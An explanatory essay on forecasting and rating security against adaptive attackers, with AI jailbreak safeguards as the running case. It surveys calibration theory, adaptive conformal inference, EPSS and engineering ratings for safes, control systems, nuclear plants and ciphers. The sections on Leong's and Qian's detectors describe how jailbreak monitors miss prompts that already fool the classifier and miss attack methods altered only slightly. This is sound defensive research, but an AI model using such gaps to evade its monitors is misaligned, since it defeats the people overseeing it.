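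In 1973, a maker of new British cars could have accurately reported an excellent security record. That record would have been a fair guide to how new cars would do the following year, as long as unprotected old cars remained plentiful. As owners scrapped the old cars, thieves would have had to return to the protected ones, and the makers would have learned how well the locks worked against thieves with no easier target.

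AI developers are in a similar position while open models with weak safeguards are available, except that downloaded models, unlike cars, don't wear out. Attacks on well-protected models will therefore come mostly from people who need something that open models can't yet do. The number of these people depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, so A's record may change when a competitor releases a new open model or fails to release one.

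### Can anyone estimate the probability of an attack?

To predict harm, a developer would need to know how likely people are to attack each model. Analysts of bioterrorism have argued for years about whether such probabilities make sense.

The argument began with the US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 risk assessment of 28 biological agents. The analysts used an event tree, a branching diagram of the steps in an attack. The branching points might include the choice of agent, the choice of target, and whether the authorities intervene in time. Experts gave a probability to each branch. The analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path and combined the result with an estimate of the damage. Engineers use the same method for nuclear accidents, where the branches are events such as a valve sticking.

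The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). Its committee objected that the analysts had treated terrorists' choices as random events, like valve failures. It recommended models in which terrorists observe the country's defences and choose whatever best serves their goals. The committee advised against basing any decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected this and other faults.

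In the two-model example, all 1,000 attackers chose A before the change. An analyst who treats this as a fixed probability would expect them all to choose A again and, at the new success rate of 1%, would forecast ten successes, but the actual number is 402. The forecast is this far off even though the analyst measured the new safeguards perfectly and was right about the attackers' past behaviour.

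*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended the use of probabilities. Officials have to divide a limited budget among many threats, so they need to compare them, and no single method is enough. A probability can express a person's belief, as Littlewood and colleagues had noted, so an expert can estimate how likely an intelligent opponent is to act in a certain way, taking known defences into account. Analysts can also use game theory or other models of terrorists' decisions to work out the probabilities in an event tree.

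This answers the objection in principle, because an analyst can give one probability for an attack on A with weak safeguards and another for an attack on A with strong ones. In practice, it makes the experts' task much harder. They have to supply a new set of probabilities for each combination of defences the officials might choose, and most of those combinations have never existed, so the experts have no record to work from.

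Brown and Cox (2011) argued against such estimates in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Their main argument is that attackers can research their options before they act, so they may know things that the defender's experts don't. The experts' probabilities can then lead to bad decisions even if they are unbiased, because attackers act on different probabilities.

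Suppose there are ten untested ways to attack a safeguard, and experts correctly judge that each has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others. An attacker who picks one at random has a 10% chance of success. An attacker who can try all ten in private and then use one that works has a 65% chance. The experts were right about every method, but multiplying the chance of an attack by their 10% would greatly underestimate the risk from the second attacker. That attacker's choice of a method is evidence that it works, because a well-prepared attacker doesn't use a method that fails.

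Brown and Cox recommend decisions that work reasonably well across the probabilities attackers might act on. This protects the defender from being badly wrong, but it can be expensive if it means preparing for attacks that nobody wants to carry out.

Game theory goes further and does not require the analyst to estimate how likely each attack is. The analyst writes down what each side can do and how much each outcome is worth to it, then looks for a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. This calculation gives the probability of an attack on A. But the standard approach assumes that both sides know each other's goals, which is rarely true of a company and the people trying to misuse its product.

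In *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks (2009) proposed a compromise in which the defender assumes that the attacker will choose whatever seems best to the attacker, but is uncertain what that is. The defender describes this uncertainty with probability distributions over the attacker's goals and beliefs, calculates the best attack for each possibility, and adds up the results. The resulting probability of each attack depends on the defence.

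The method can be tried on the two models. Let v be the value to an attacker of a success on B, as a share of the value of a success on A. The chance of success is 50% on B and p on A. If nothing else matters to the attacker, B is the better choice when

0.5 × v > p

Before the change, p was 10%, so only attackers with v above 20% would have preferred B. After the change, p is 1%, so all attackers with v above 2% prefer B. Suppose the developer believes that v is spread evenly between 0% and 10% across the attackers. Then nobody uses B at first, and 80% move to it after the change, as in the example. The other 20% stay because B is almost useless to them.

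Analysts can also use this calculation for defences that don't exist yet. If the developer could only lower the success rate on A to 3%, the threshold would be 6%, and 40% of attackers would move. An analyst who assumed fixed probabilities would have to guess that share.

The model's weak point is its assumption about v. If the developer had assumed that v ranges from 0% to 4%, the model would predict that half of the attackers leave after the original change, instead of four fifths. The model also leaves out the effort of switching and the fear of being caught, and it assumes that attackers know their chances on both AI models, when many would find out only by trying. Adding these factors would make it more realistic but would require more guesses. Some security ratings leave out the likelihood of an attack because of such difficulties.

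The developer can estimate some of the inputs by testing. Testers can attack both models to give reasonable estimates of the success rates for the attackers the developer has in mind, and they can measure how much useful help B provides. These tests don't measure what attackers want, and the few attackers whom developers catch and study may not resemble the rest.

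## Can a forecast stay calibrated against an opponent who reacts?

A developer could make forecasts, compare them with what happens, and correct them over time, without any theory of what attackers want. Mathematicians have proved that this can work, in a limited sense, even when an opponent chooses events to make the forecaster look wrong.

A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, events it rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the sequence of events. A forecaster that can randomise can bring its stated probabilities as close to the observed frequencies as it likes, whatever sequence Nature picks. Without randomising, any forecaster will be badly calibrated on some sequence.

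### A forecaster who tosses a coin

Suppose that each morning a developer announces the probability of a breach that day, and that an attacker who can break in at will reads the announcement. The attacker breaks in whenever the forecast is 50% or lower and stays away whenever it is higher. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, use this rule to show why predictable forecasters fail. A breach follows every forecast of 30% and no forecast of 70%. Every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points, whatever method produced it. Keeping the forecasts secret doesn't help if the attacker knows the method and can work out the forecast.

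Now suppose the developer tosses a coin each day to choose between a forecast of 49% and one of 51%. The attacker would like to break in only on the 49% days, but has to decide before the coin lands. If the attacker breaks in on half of all days, breaches follow about half of the 49% forecasts and about half of the 51% forecasts, so both are off by only one point. If the attacker breaks in every day, the developer sees that both forecasts are too low and moves to higher ones. The attacker may know the method, the whole history and the odds of the coin, but not the result of the next toss.

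Gupta and Ramdas found that the developer doesn't need the coin if it may announce a narrow range, such as 49% to 51%, and be judged by whichever end is closer to what happened. Even an attacker who knows everything about the forecast then can't keep the forecasts from being calibrated. Ranges also reduce the error faster than randomisation does. The worst-case error beyond a small tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of forecasts, rather than 1/√T, so halving it takes twice as many forecasts instead of four times as many.

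Both results are about the long run. A developer that forecasts daily has 365 outcomes after a year, but one that forecasts quarterly has 40 after ten years, and by then it will have replaced its model many times.

Real attackers also want to get past the safeguard, not to make the developer's forecasts wrong. If an attacker succeeds every day, the developer learns to forecast a 100% chance of success and is then perfectly calibrated, but the system is no safer.

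### Calibration without skill

Suppose that attempts alternate between failure and success. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of success is calibrated, because half of the attempts succeed, but the forecasts don't indicate which ones will.

Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* separates calibration from expertise by splitting the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, into two parts that add up to it. The calibration score measures how far each stated probability is from how often the event happened when that probability was given. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among events that received the same forecast. Lower is better for all three scores. The table shows them for three forecasters facing the alternating sequence.

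| Forecaster | Forecast before a 0 | Forecast before a 1 | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Knows the pattern | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows the pattern but has the labels backwards | 80% | 20% | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

The third forecaster has the worst Brier score but is more useful than the first, since anyone who has watched for a while can translate "80%" into "this will fail". Foster and Hart prove that one can make such corrections as the outcomes come in, without losing the expertise. No similar correction makes "always 50%" informative. Because a forecaster can make the calibration score arbitrarily small without any expertise, Foster and Hart recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score instead.

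Calibration also doesn't depend on when breaches happen. Suppose a developer forecasts a 1% chance of a breach every day for 1,000 days, and breaches happen on ten of them. The forecasts are calibrated whether those ten days are scattered over the whole period or are the last ten, after somebody publishes a new jailbreak. In the second case, the developer was still forecasting 1% while breaches were happening every day, so the forecasts were useless when the risk was highest.

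### Adjusting a forecast after each mistake

Adaptive conformal inference applies the same continual correction to forecasts that give a range. Gibbs and Candès (2021) designed it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* for data whose distribution changes in unknown ways. It can be added to any forecasting model.

Suppose that a developer wants to predict how many jailbreak attempts its filter will flag each day, with a range that is wrong on 10% of days. Its model predicts 200 a day, and its past errors were spread evenly between 0 and 100. The method then works as follows:

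1. Set a working error rate, α_t, which starts at the target, α = 0.1.
2. Choose a range wide enough to have covered a share 1 − α_t of past errors. At the start this is 200 ± 90, or 110 to 290.
3. At the end of the day, record err_t = 1 if the count was outside the range and 0 if it was inside.
4. Update the working rate: α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

The step size, γ, controls how strongly the method reacts. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. With that value, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next range. A hit raises the rate by 0.0005, which narrows the range slightly, so it takes nine hits to cancel one miss.

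Now attackers adopt a new technique, and the daily count jumps to 296 and stays there. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the developer keeps using the old record of errors.

| Days after the jump | Working rate α_t | Upper end of range | Is 296 inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 290.00 | No |
| 2 | 0.0955 | 290.45 | No |
| 14 | 0.0415 | 295.85 | No |
| 15 | 0.0370 | 296.30 | Yes |
| 21 | 0.0400 | 296.00 | Yes |
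| 22 | 0.0405 | 295.95 | No |
| 23 | 0.0360 | 296.40 | Yes |

The range misses on each of the first 14 days. After day 22 it settles into a cycle of nine hits and one miss, which exactly matches the target miss rate of 10%. It misses 22 times over the first 100 days and 112 times over the first 1,000, so the long-run frequency approaches the target. But the misses cluster at the start, when the developer most needs a good forecast.

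Gibbs and Candès prove that the frequency of misses always approaches the target, with no assumptions about the data. If the working rate falls below zero, the range includes every possible number, so it can't miss and the rate has to rise again. Something similar happens if the rate goes above one. The working rate is therefore stuck between −γ and 1 + γ. Since each update moves it by γ times the difference between the target and the actual error, the accumulated difference can't grow without limit either. After T forecasts:

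|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With the numbers in the example, the right-hand side is 181/T. After a year of daily forecasts that is about 50 percentage points, so the guarantee is nearly worthless. After 10,000 forecasts it is 1.8 points. A busy AI service may receive 10,000 prompts very quickly, so the guarantee could be useful for forecasts about single prompts, if someone checks each one.

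A larger step reacts faster. With γ = 0.05, the range in the example would miss only twice before it caught up, but it would also swing more in quiet periods. Gibbs and Candès (2023) acknowledge in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* that the best step size depends on how fast the data are changing, which nobody knows in advance. Their newer method runs several step sizes side by side and favours those that have recently done well. This should help against attackers too, although they can change their pace just after the method has settled on a small step size.

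The guarantee can also hold when the forecasts are useless. If the daily count jumps to 2,000 instead of 296, no range based on the old errors is wide enough. After 23 misses the working rate drops below zero, and the developer's range becomes "any number at all". From then on the method gives that range on nine days out of ten and a far too narrow one on the tenth, which meets the 10% target. The developer could fix this by adding the new errors to its record, but only after enough of them have accumulated. In the 2023 paper, Gibbs and Candès discuss other researchers' related criticism that the original method may hit its target because ranges that are too wide make up for ranges that are too narrow.

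The original method has done well on data that change over time without an opponent's interference. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict ranges for how much stock prices would fluctuate, aiming to be right 90% of the time. It stayed close to 90% over any two-year stretch for all 12 stocks they examined. A version without the updates failed to cover the fluctuations of one of these stocks, the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, in the 2008 financial crisis. However, nobody was manipulating Fannie Mae's share price to make the predictions fail, so this example doesn't test the method against an opponent who reacts.

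### The price of staying on target

A developer might want a stricter guarantee that the frequency of misses never strays far from 10%. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) works out the downside of this guarantee if the data turn out not to change. The guarantee requires that after any number of forecasts, T, the share of misses is within κT^(−β) of the target. A larger β makes the rule stricter.

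The rule can be too strict even for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Over 10,000 forecasts with a 10% error rate, this forecaster expects 1,000 misses, but chance typically moves the total by about 30. With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the rule allows a deviation of about 315 misses, which chance will almost never produce. With β = 0.7, it allows a deviation of only about eight, so the forecaster would keep breaking it.

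The forecaster can obey the stricter rule only by overriding good forecasts. When one more miss would break the limit, the forecaster has to give a range that includes every possible outcome, and when one more hit would break it, the forecaster has to miss on purpose by giving an empty range.

Gui and colleagues prove that the threshold is β = 1/2. Up to that value, the rule does not make mistakes accumulate faster than the √T rate that comes from having to learn from data. Above it, the number of forecasts that differ from the ideal ones grows at least in proportion to T^β. The fixed-step method in the example satisfies the rule with β = 1, so a constant share of its forecasts must differ from the ideal, however long the record. A manager who requires forecasts to be almost exactly on target in every period will therefore get worse forecasts whenever attackers are doing nothing new.

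### Breaches that nobody labels

All these methods depend on finding out, soon after each forecast, whether it was right. A developer can easily count the attempts its filter flagged yesterday but not the ones that got through.

Suppose the developer uses the same update rule to set how strict its filter is, aiming to miss 1% of attacks. Each miss makes the filter stricter, and each attack it seems to have stopped makes it a little more lenient. If the developer notices only one miss in five, the method will still bring the *recorded* miss rate to 1%, as the proof guarantees, but the true rate will settle at about 5%. An unnoticed attack may even make the filter more lenient, if the developer counts the prompt as one it handled correctly.

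The forecast also takes longer to recover when results arrive late. In the example with 296 attempts a day, the range caught up after 14 days because the developer learned each result the same evening. If every result took 30 days to arrive, the developer would spend the first month adjusting to the old attacks, and the range would miss for about 44 days in a row.

Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that labels typically don't arrive in real time in working safety systems. A monitor can instead look for changes in the prompts themselves. It can warn the developer that the old failure rate may no longer apply, but it can't measure the new one.

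### Alarms for new kinds of attack

Leong's monitor tracks the scores that a safety classifier gives to incoming prompts. It compares the latest 100 scores with an earlier set from harmless prompts, and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ by more than they normally would by chance. Leong tried it on four classifiers and five kinds of change, in 800 runs. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 of a different kind, such as reworded harmful requests or jailbreaks from public collections.

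The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run. Leong counts 86.8% of the runs as proper detections, in which the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came on average 39.7 prompts after the change. The average ranged from about 24 prompts for some combinations of classifier and change to 94 for the slowest.

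These figures come from abrupt, synthetic changes. The traffic switched in one step from entirely harmless to mostly harmful prompts, so the monitor may have detected the increase in harmful prompts rather than anything new about them. On a public service, a new jailbreak would start as a tiny share of the traffic. In a simulation with smaller shares, the monitor could detect 80% of the changes only when the new prompts made up at least 20% of the traffic, and detection took about 365 prompts. A different test, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 4% after about 930 prompts. But in one of two runs on more varied harmless traffic, that test raised false alarms almost all the time.

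Ordinary variety in the traffic also raised the main monitor's false-alarm rate, which went from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong mixed in harmless prompts from other sources, such as creative writing and computer code. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Leong's most worrying result concerns 22 prompts that had fooled one of the classifiers. Leong streamed them past the monitor watching that classifier, and the monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. This is unsurprising, because the monitor receives only the classifier's scores, and a prompt that fools the classifier scores like a harmless one. The figure is rough with so few prompts, but a monitor of this kind is clearly better at detecting attacks that the classifier already scores as suspicious.

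*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal representation of each prompt, the numbers the model computes while processing it, to test whether recent attacks fit any method the developer already knows. For each known method, the detector calculates the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new prompt. If that share is tiny for every known method, the attack may come from a new one. The detector averages this evidence over ten prompts and raises an alarm only if the average stays above a threshold three times in a row. A switch from one known method to another should therefore not trigger an alarm.

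They tested it with eleven attack methods on four open models, hiding one method at a time. Each stream had 1,000 attack prompts and switched to the hidden method halfway through. The detector flagged the new method in 45.8% of the streams. A second version, which adds up evidence over the whole stream, flagged it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that stayed with one known method. The detection rates are uncertain because there were only eleven methods, with 95% intervals of 34% to 63% for the first version and 49% to 79% for the second.

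Twelve prompts after a switch, the old method no longer affects the first detector's decisions, but it may affect the second's indefinitely. Twelve prompts is the minimum before a decision can be based only on the new method, not the average delay before an alarm.

The more a method differed from the closest known one, the more often the detectors caught it. Across the eleven methods, the correlation between difference and detection rate was 0.98. An attacker who changes a familiar method just enough to get it past a filter might therefore go undetected.

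Qian and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Llama 2 to see how much an alarm would help an existing filter. MTK, one of the detectors whose thresholds proved unstable in earlier tests, stopped 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. It stopped 47.1% with the first alarm added and 49.7% with the second. The alarms sent another 8.0% and 10.9% of the prompts, respectively, for stricter review, which the calculation assumes always prevents a harmful answer. The streams were again artificial and contained only attacks, whereas a real developer would first have to pick the attacks out from millions of harmless prompts.

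### Forecasting which software flaws attackers will use

Short-range forecasts of attackers' behaviour work in at least one part of security. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attempts to exploit a published software vulnerability will be observed in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes new scores for every published vulnerability each day. According to FIRST's *The EPSS Model*, the system learns from past data how the characteristics of vulnerabilities relate to observed exploitation, then uses fresh information to update the scores. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports that this information includes a vulnerability's age, the software's maker, online mentions and whether anyone has published code that exploits it.

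The daily refresh can change a score substantially. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) gives the example of a vulnerability published in December 2025, whose score rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% at 30 days. In March the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the vulnerability to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used.

Such jumps are a reason not to extend a 30-day forecast to a year. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) converts a 30-day probability p into a yearly one with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30), which applies the same p to every 30-day period. For the vulnerability in the example, the formula gives about 35% from the first score and almost 100% from the second, 23 days later.

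The people who run EPSS replace the underlying model less often, every one to two years so far. The third version, from March 2023, became slightly less accurate over the following two years, according to *Introducing EPSS v4* by Empirical Security, the company that now maintains the model. That version declined much more slowly than the jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged for nine months, perhaps because the daily inputs let an old model respond to new events.

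The fifth version came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one would score 1. In Foster and Hart's terms, this is evidence of skill rather than calibration, because doubling every small probability would leave the ranking unchanged. The company says it has also improved the calibration, but the announcement gives no figure for it.

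The fourth version of EPSS did less well in an outside test. Martinuz and Ceravolo took vulnerabilities published between mid-March and December 2025 and selected the 5% with the highest EPSS scores 30 days after publication. These included 16 of the 40 that CISA added to its catalogue over the next 180 days. Selecting by severity instead found only five. For vulnerabilities from the first quarter of 2026, selecting by EPSS found three of 11 and selecting by severity found four. The test is harder than the task EPSS was built for, because it covers a longer period and leaves out everything CISA had already listed. The drop from 16 in 40 to three in 11 could easily be due to chance.

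EPSS also has a labelling problem, because it can learn only from exploitation that somebody observes. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all vulnerabilities known to have been exploited never turned up in more than 0.02% of organisations. Attacks that rare are easy to miss. Attackers could also use the public scores to choose low-scoring vulnerabilities, which defenders tend to fix last. But if many did, some of the new attacks would show up in the following months' data, and the model's operators could retrain it.

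The operators can do this because they have so much data. Empirical Security reported evidence that about 12,000 vulnerabilities were exploited each month in 2025, and the fifth version of the model scores more than 318,000. Suppose the model gives each of 2,000 vulnerabilities a 10% chance of being exploited within 30 days. If the forecasts are right and the cases are independent, attackers will exploit about 200 of them in that time, and almost certainly between 160 and 240. If the number is 300, the operators know within a month that something is wrong. Attacks often come in waves, so the real margin is wider, but the operators can test the forecasts again every month.

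An AI developer that sees thousands of jailbreak attempts a month might similarly forecast which newly posted jailbreaks will become popular, and learn quickly from its mistakes. It can't do this for catastrophes. Suppose experts put the probability of a catastrophic misuse of AI at 1% a year. If they are right, the chance of ten years without one is 90%. If the true figure is 10% a year, the chance is still 35%, so a decade without a catastrophe would barely distinguish the two. By the engineers' 3/n rule, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1% a year, and attackers, models and safeguards would have to stay the same throughout.

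## What does security engineering rate instead of failure frequency?

Nobody can wait 300 years to find out whether a safe, a power station or a cipher is secure enough. Security engineers usually leave the likelihood of an attack out of their ratings. They assume an attack, specify what the attacker has to work with, and ask whether the defence holds. In the formula for expected harm, they leave out the number of attempts and rate only the chance that an attempt succeeds, for one kind of attacker at a time.

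The result is a conditional claim that the defence will hold against an attacker who has no more than the specified tools, skills and time. The claim can stay true when attackers become more numerous or move to another target, but it is useful only if the real attackers resemble the one in the rating. Each branch of security has its own way of deciding which attackers to plan for.

### Minutes of resistance

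The American testing company UL rates burglary-resistant safes by how long they resist attack with a stated set of tools. The rating counts only the time testers spend using the tools. A TL-15 safe withstands 15 minutes of attack with hand tools, drills and similar portable equipment. A TL-30 safe withstands 30 minutes, and the testers may also use power saws and cutting wheels. For a TRTL-30 rating, they may also use a torch.

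The owner can compare the rating with the time help takes to arrive. If an alarm goes off two minutes after the burglars start and the guards need another 15, the burglars have 17 minutes. A TL-30 safe is then good enough, but a TL-15 safe may not be. The owner doesn't need burglary statistics for this, but has to assume that the burglars will bring nothing better than the tools on the list. The rating doesn't cover a much faster cutting tool that comes onto the market later.

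### Points for an attack

The Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating and certifying the security of smart cards, firewalls and other computer products. Evaluators look for weaknesses in a product, work out how an attacker could exploit each one, and try the attacks where necessary. They then score each successful attack for attack potential, which covers the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. The table gives the range of scores in *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluators' manual, which corresponds to the international standard ISO/IEC 18045.

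| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 (up to a day) | 19 (more than six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (known to a few individuals) |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (at least a month, or at least 100 samples) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several kinds of custom equipment) |

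The evaluator adds up the five scores. A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High. The result depends on the easiest successful attack. If that attack scores 21, an attacker with High potential can break the product, so the evaluator can certify resistance only up to Moderate.

In the manual's example, network users log in at unguarded terminals with a number of four to six digits. The system rejects repeated digits and runs such as 3456. In the worst case, the user picks only four digits. That leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 numbers, or 5,026 after removing the 14 runs. A lockout after failed logins limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so the attacker needs an average of 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours, to find the number.

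That is more than a day and less than a week, so the time scores 1. A layman can carry out the attack with ordinary equipment, no special knowledge and free access, so the other four scores are 0 and the total is 1. The product fails at every level of certification. If every user had to choose six digits, the average attack would take about 52 days and score 7, which is still Basic.

A score can also fall sharply without any change to the product. Suppose the easiest attack on a device takes an expert (6 points) two months (7) and needs restricted documents (3), brief access (1) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 21. If somebody then publishes software that lets a layman carry out the same attack in an afternoon with an ordinary computer, the score drops to 1, the point for brief access.

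Certifiers know that their results go out of date quickly. In *Scheme Note 22* (2022), the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security asks evaluators to repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if the search is at least 30 days old by the time of the final report.

### Levels defined by the attacker

The IEC 62443 standards cover the control systems of factories, refineries and power grids. The Common Criteria method starts with an attack and asks what it would take. IEC 62443 starts with a type of attacker and asks what it would take to stop them. Its four security levels appear in ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from an industry alliance:

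| Level | Violation to protect against | Attacker's means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

A plant's owner divides the control system into zones whose equipment has similar security needs, assesses the risks, and sets a target security level for each zone. Suppliers state the level their products can reach when installed properly. Once the system is running, the owner measures the level it has achieved and makes up any shortfall in other ways, such as tighter physical security.

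Each level has a list of technical requirements in seven groups, including user identification, data confidentiality and timely response to events. An assessor can check a zone against the list without attacking it, which makes the rating easy and repeatable. But the claim that a zone with these features withstands an attacker with moderate resources depends on the judgement of the committee that wrote the list.

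### Security levels and safety integrity levels

Braband (2017), who works on railway signalling at Siemens, argues in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* that security levels don't simply match the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, although both scales run from 1 to 4. Engineers can often use statistics to support a safety integrity level, which corresponds to a range of failure probabilities. A security level corresponds to a type of attacker, and Braband doesn't think statistics can support it, because the threat may change as soon as somebody discovers a new vulnerability and because targeted attacks don't happen at random.

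The two scales overlap at the lowest level. Security level 1 concerns casual and accidental violations, and safety engineers already have to plan for operators' mistakes and foreseeable misuse. Braband compared the 41 requirements for level 1 with railway safety standards. The standards directly covered more than half, and railway systems usually met about another quarter through good practice. He therefore proposes that every safety-related signalling system should meet level 1. Higher levels concern deliberate attacks, for which the safety standards are much less useful.

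In 2015 a draft part of IEC 62443 tried to calculate security levels from risk, much as safety engineers do. The user rated a threat's likelihood and its impact from 1 to 5, multiplied the two numbers to get a risk R, and divided by 4, which the draft treated as tolerable. The target level was then

min(4, ⌊R/4 − 1/4⌋)

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A risk of 8 gives level 1, a risk of 9 gives level 2 and a risk of 16 gives level 3. The draft failed its vote, and Braband explains what was wrong with it. Nobody justified the 4. The formula produces a single number, while the rest of the standard needs a level for each of the seven groups of requirements. The result also describes a reduction in risk, whereas the other parts define levels by type of attacker, and the draft didn't explain how the two are related.

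Multiplying the ratings is also a mistake, because the numbers from 1 to 5 only give an order, like "trivial, minor, moderate, major, critical", and "minor" can't be multiplied by "likely". A likely threat with minor impact (likelihood 4 × impact 2) and an unlikely one with major impact (likelihood 2 × impact 4) both get a risk of 8. But if each step in impact means ten times as much damage and each step in likelihood means twice as many attacks, the second threat is 25 times as bad as the first. Braband calls it a fallacy to quantify risk reduction for IT security the way safety engineers do.

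He prefers a German railway guideline that avoids likelihoods. Assessors score a realistic attacker from 2 to 4 for resources and again for know-how, then look up a provisional level in a table. For an attacker with medium resources and knowledge of the particular system, that level is 3. The assessors may lower it by one if the attacker would have to come to the site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if the attack would do little to endanger safety. One is the maximum reduction, even if all three apply.

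Braband accepts that this approach could be too narrow, since it focuses much more on the attacker than on the different ways to attack. He suggests using an ordinary risk matrix afterwards as a check. If a scenario still looks intolerable, either the assessors chose too weak an attacker or the scenario involves a risk other than safety, such as damage to the operator's reputation.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

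American nuclear regulators describe the attacker in more detail. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* explains that the "design basis threat" is the most severe attack that a plant's security force must be able to repel. Since a 2007 revision, this threat has included attackers who can split into several teams and enter at more than one point.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests plants against this threat with "force-on-force" exercises, in which a mock attack team tries to reach and disable key safety equipment. According to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026), the NRC had tested 57 of the country's 68 plants by 1998, and the attackers could have caused a meltdown at 27 of those 57 (47%). These plants failed even though their owners had strengthened security before the tests. Real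 attacks on nuclear plants are too rare for a count of them to have revealed the problem.

Nuclear plants have since improved. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* reports one failure in 23 exercises in 2014, and Lyman puts the more recent failure rate at 5% to 10% of plants a year.

These are failure rates too, but they are easier to compare from year to year because the regulator controls the attacker. Plant operators used to assemble mock attack forces from security officers and police, which made the results inconsistent. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, the attackers now train to a common standard for fitness, tactics and weapons. But exercises are few, and plants know in advance when one is coming. One failure in 23 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 19%. If a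 plant passes its one exercise in three years, that result alone is very weak statistical evidence that the plant is secure.

The larger weakness is the choice of threat. Lyman writes that before September 2001 the main worries were truck bombs and ground assaults by armed groups, not hijacked airliners. Passing every exercise would therefore have shown nothing about whether a plant could withstand an aircraft. The September 11 attackers considered a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it, partly because they wrongly believed the airspace was protected. The NRC later planned for a larger attacking force but never required plants to defend themselves against aircraft.

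After the attacks, everyone could at least see which assumption had failed. A failure rate doesn't come with a list of the assumptions behind it, so its users may not notice when one stops being true.

### The strength of a cipher

Cryptographers use the simplest model of an attacker, defined only by how many calculations the attacker can perform. They measure a cipher's strength in bits. A strength of 128 bits means that the best known attack needs about 2^128 steps, or 3.4 × 10^38. If the best attack is to try every key, and the attacker can try 10^18 keys a second, the full search would take about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe. Cryptographers don't need to estimate the attacker's motives to give this rating, and doubling the number of attackers only halves the search time.

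The weakness of this rating is that it depends on the best known attack. If somebody finds a method that cuts the work to 2^64 steps, the attack would take about 18 seconds at the same speed.

A record of past attacks would not have warned anybody. In 20 years at that speed, attackers would have tried about two trillionths of the keys and almost certainly failed, whether or not a shortcut existed. The cipher's owner could go 20 years without a breach and then lose everything within a day of the shortcut's discovery.

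However, cryptographers rely on a kind of track record as well as calculation. They believe that a shortcut probably doesn't exist because many capable people have looked for one and failed. This record is measured in expert effort instead of time, much as Littlewood and colleagues wanted for computer systems. Like other track records, it counts for less if a new kind of attacker arrives who searches differently or much harder.

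### Weaknesses that had always existed

AI models now search for such shortcuts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two results that its researchers obtained with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither affected any system in production.

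On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They told the US government first. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and they are keeping their methods secret.

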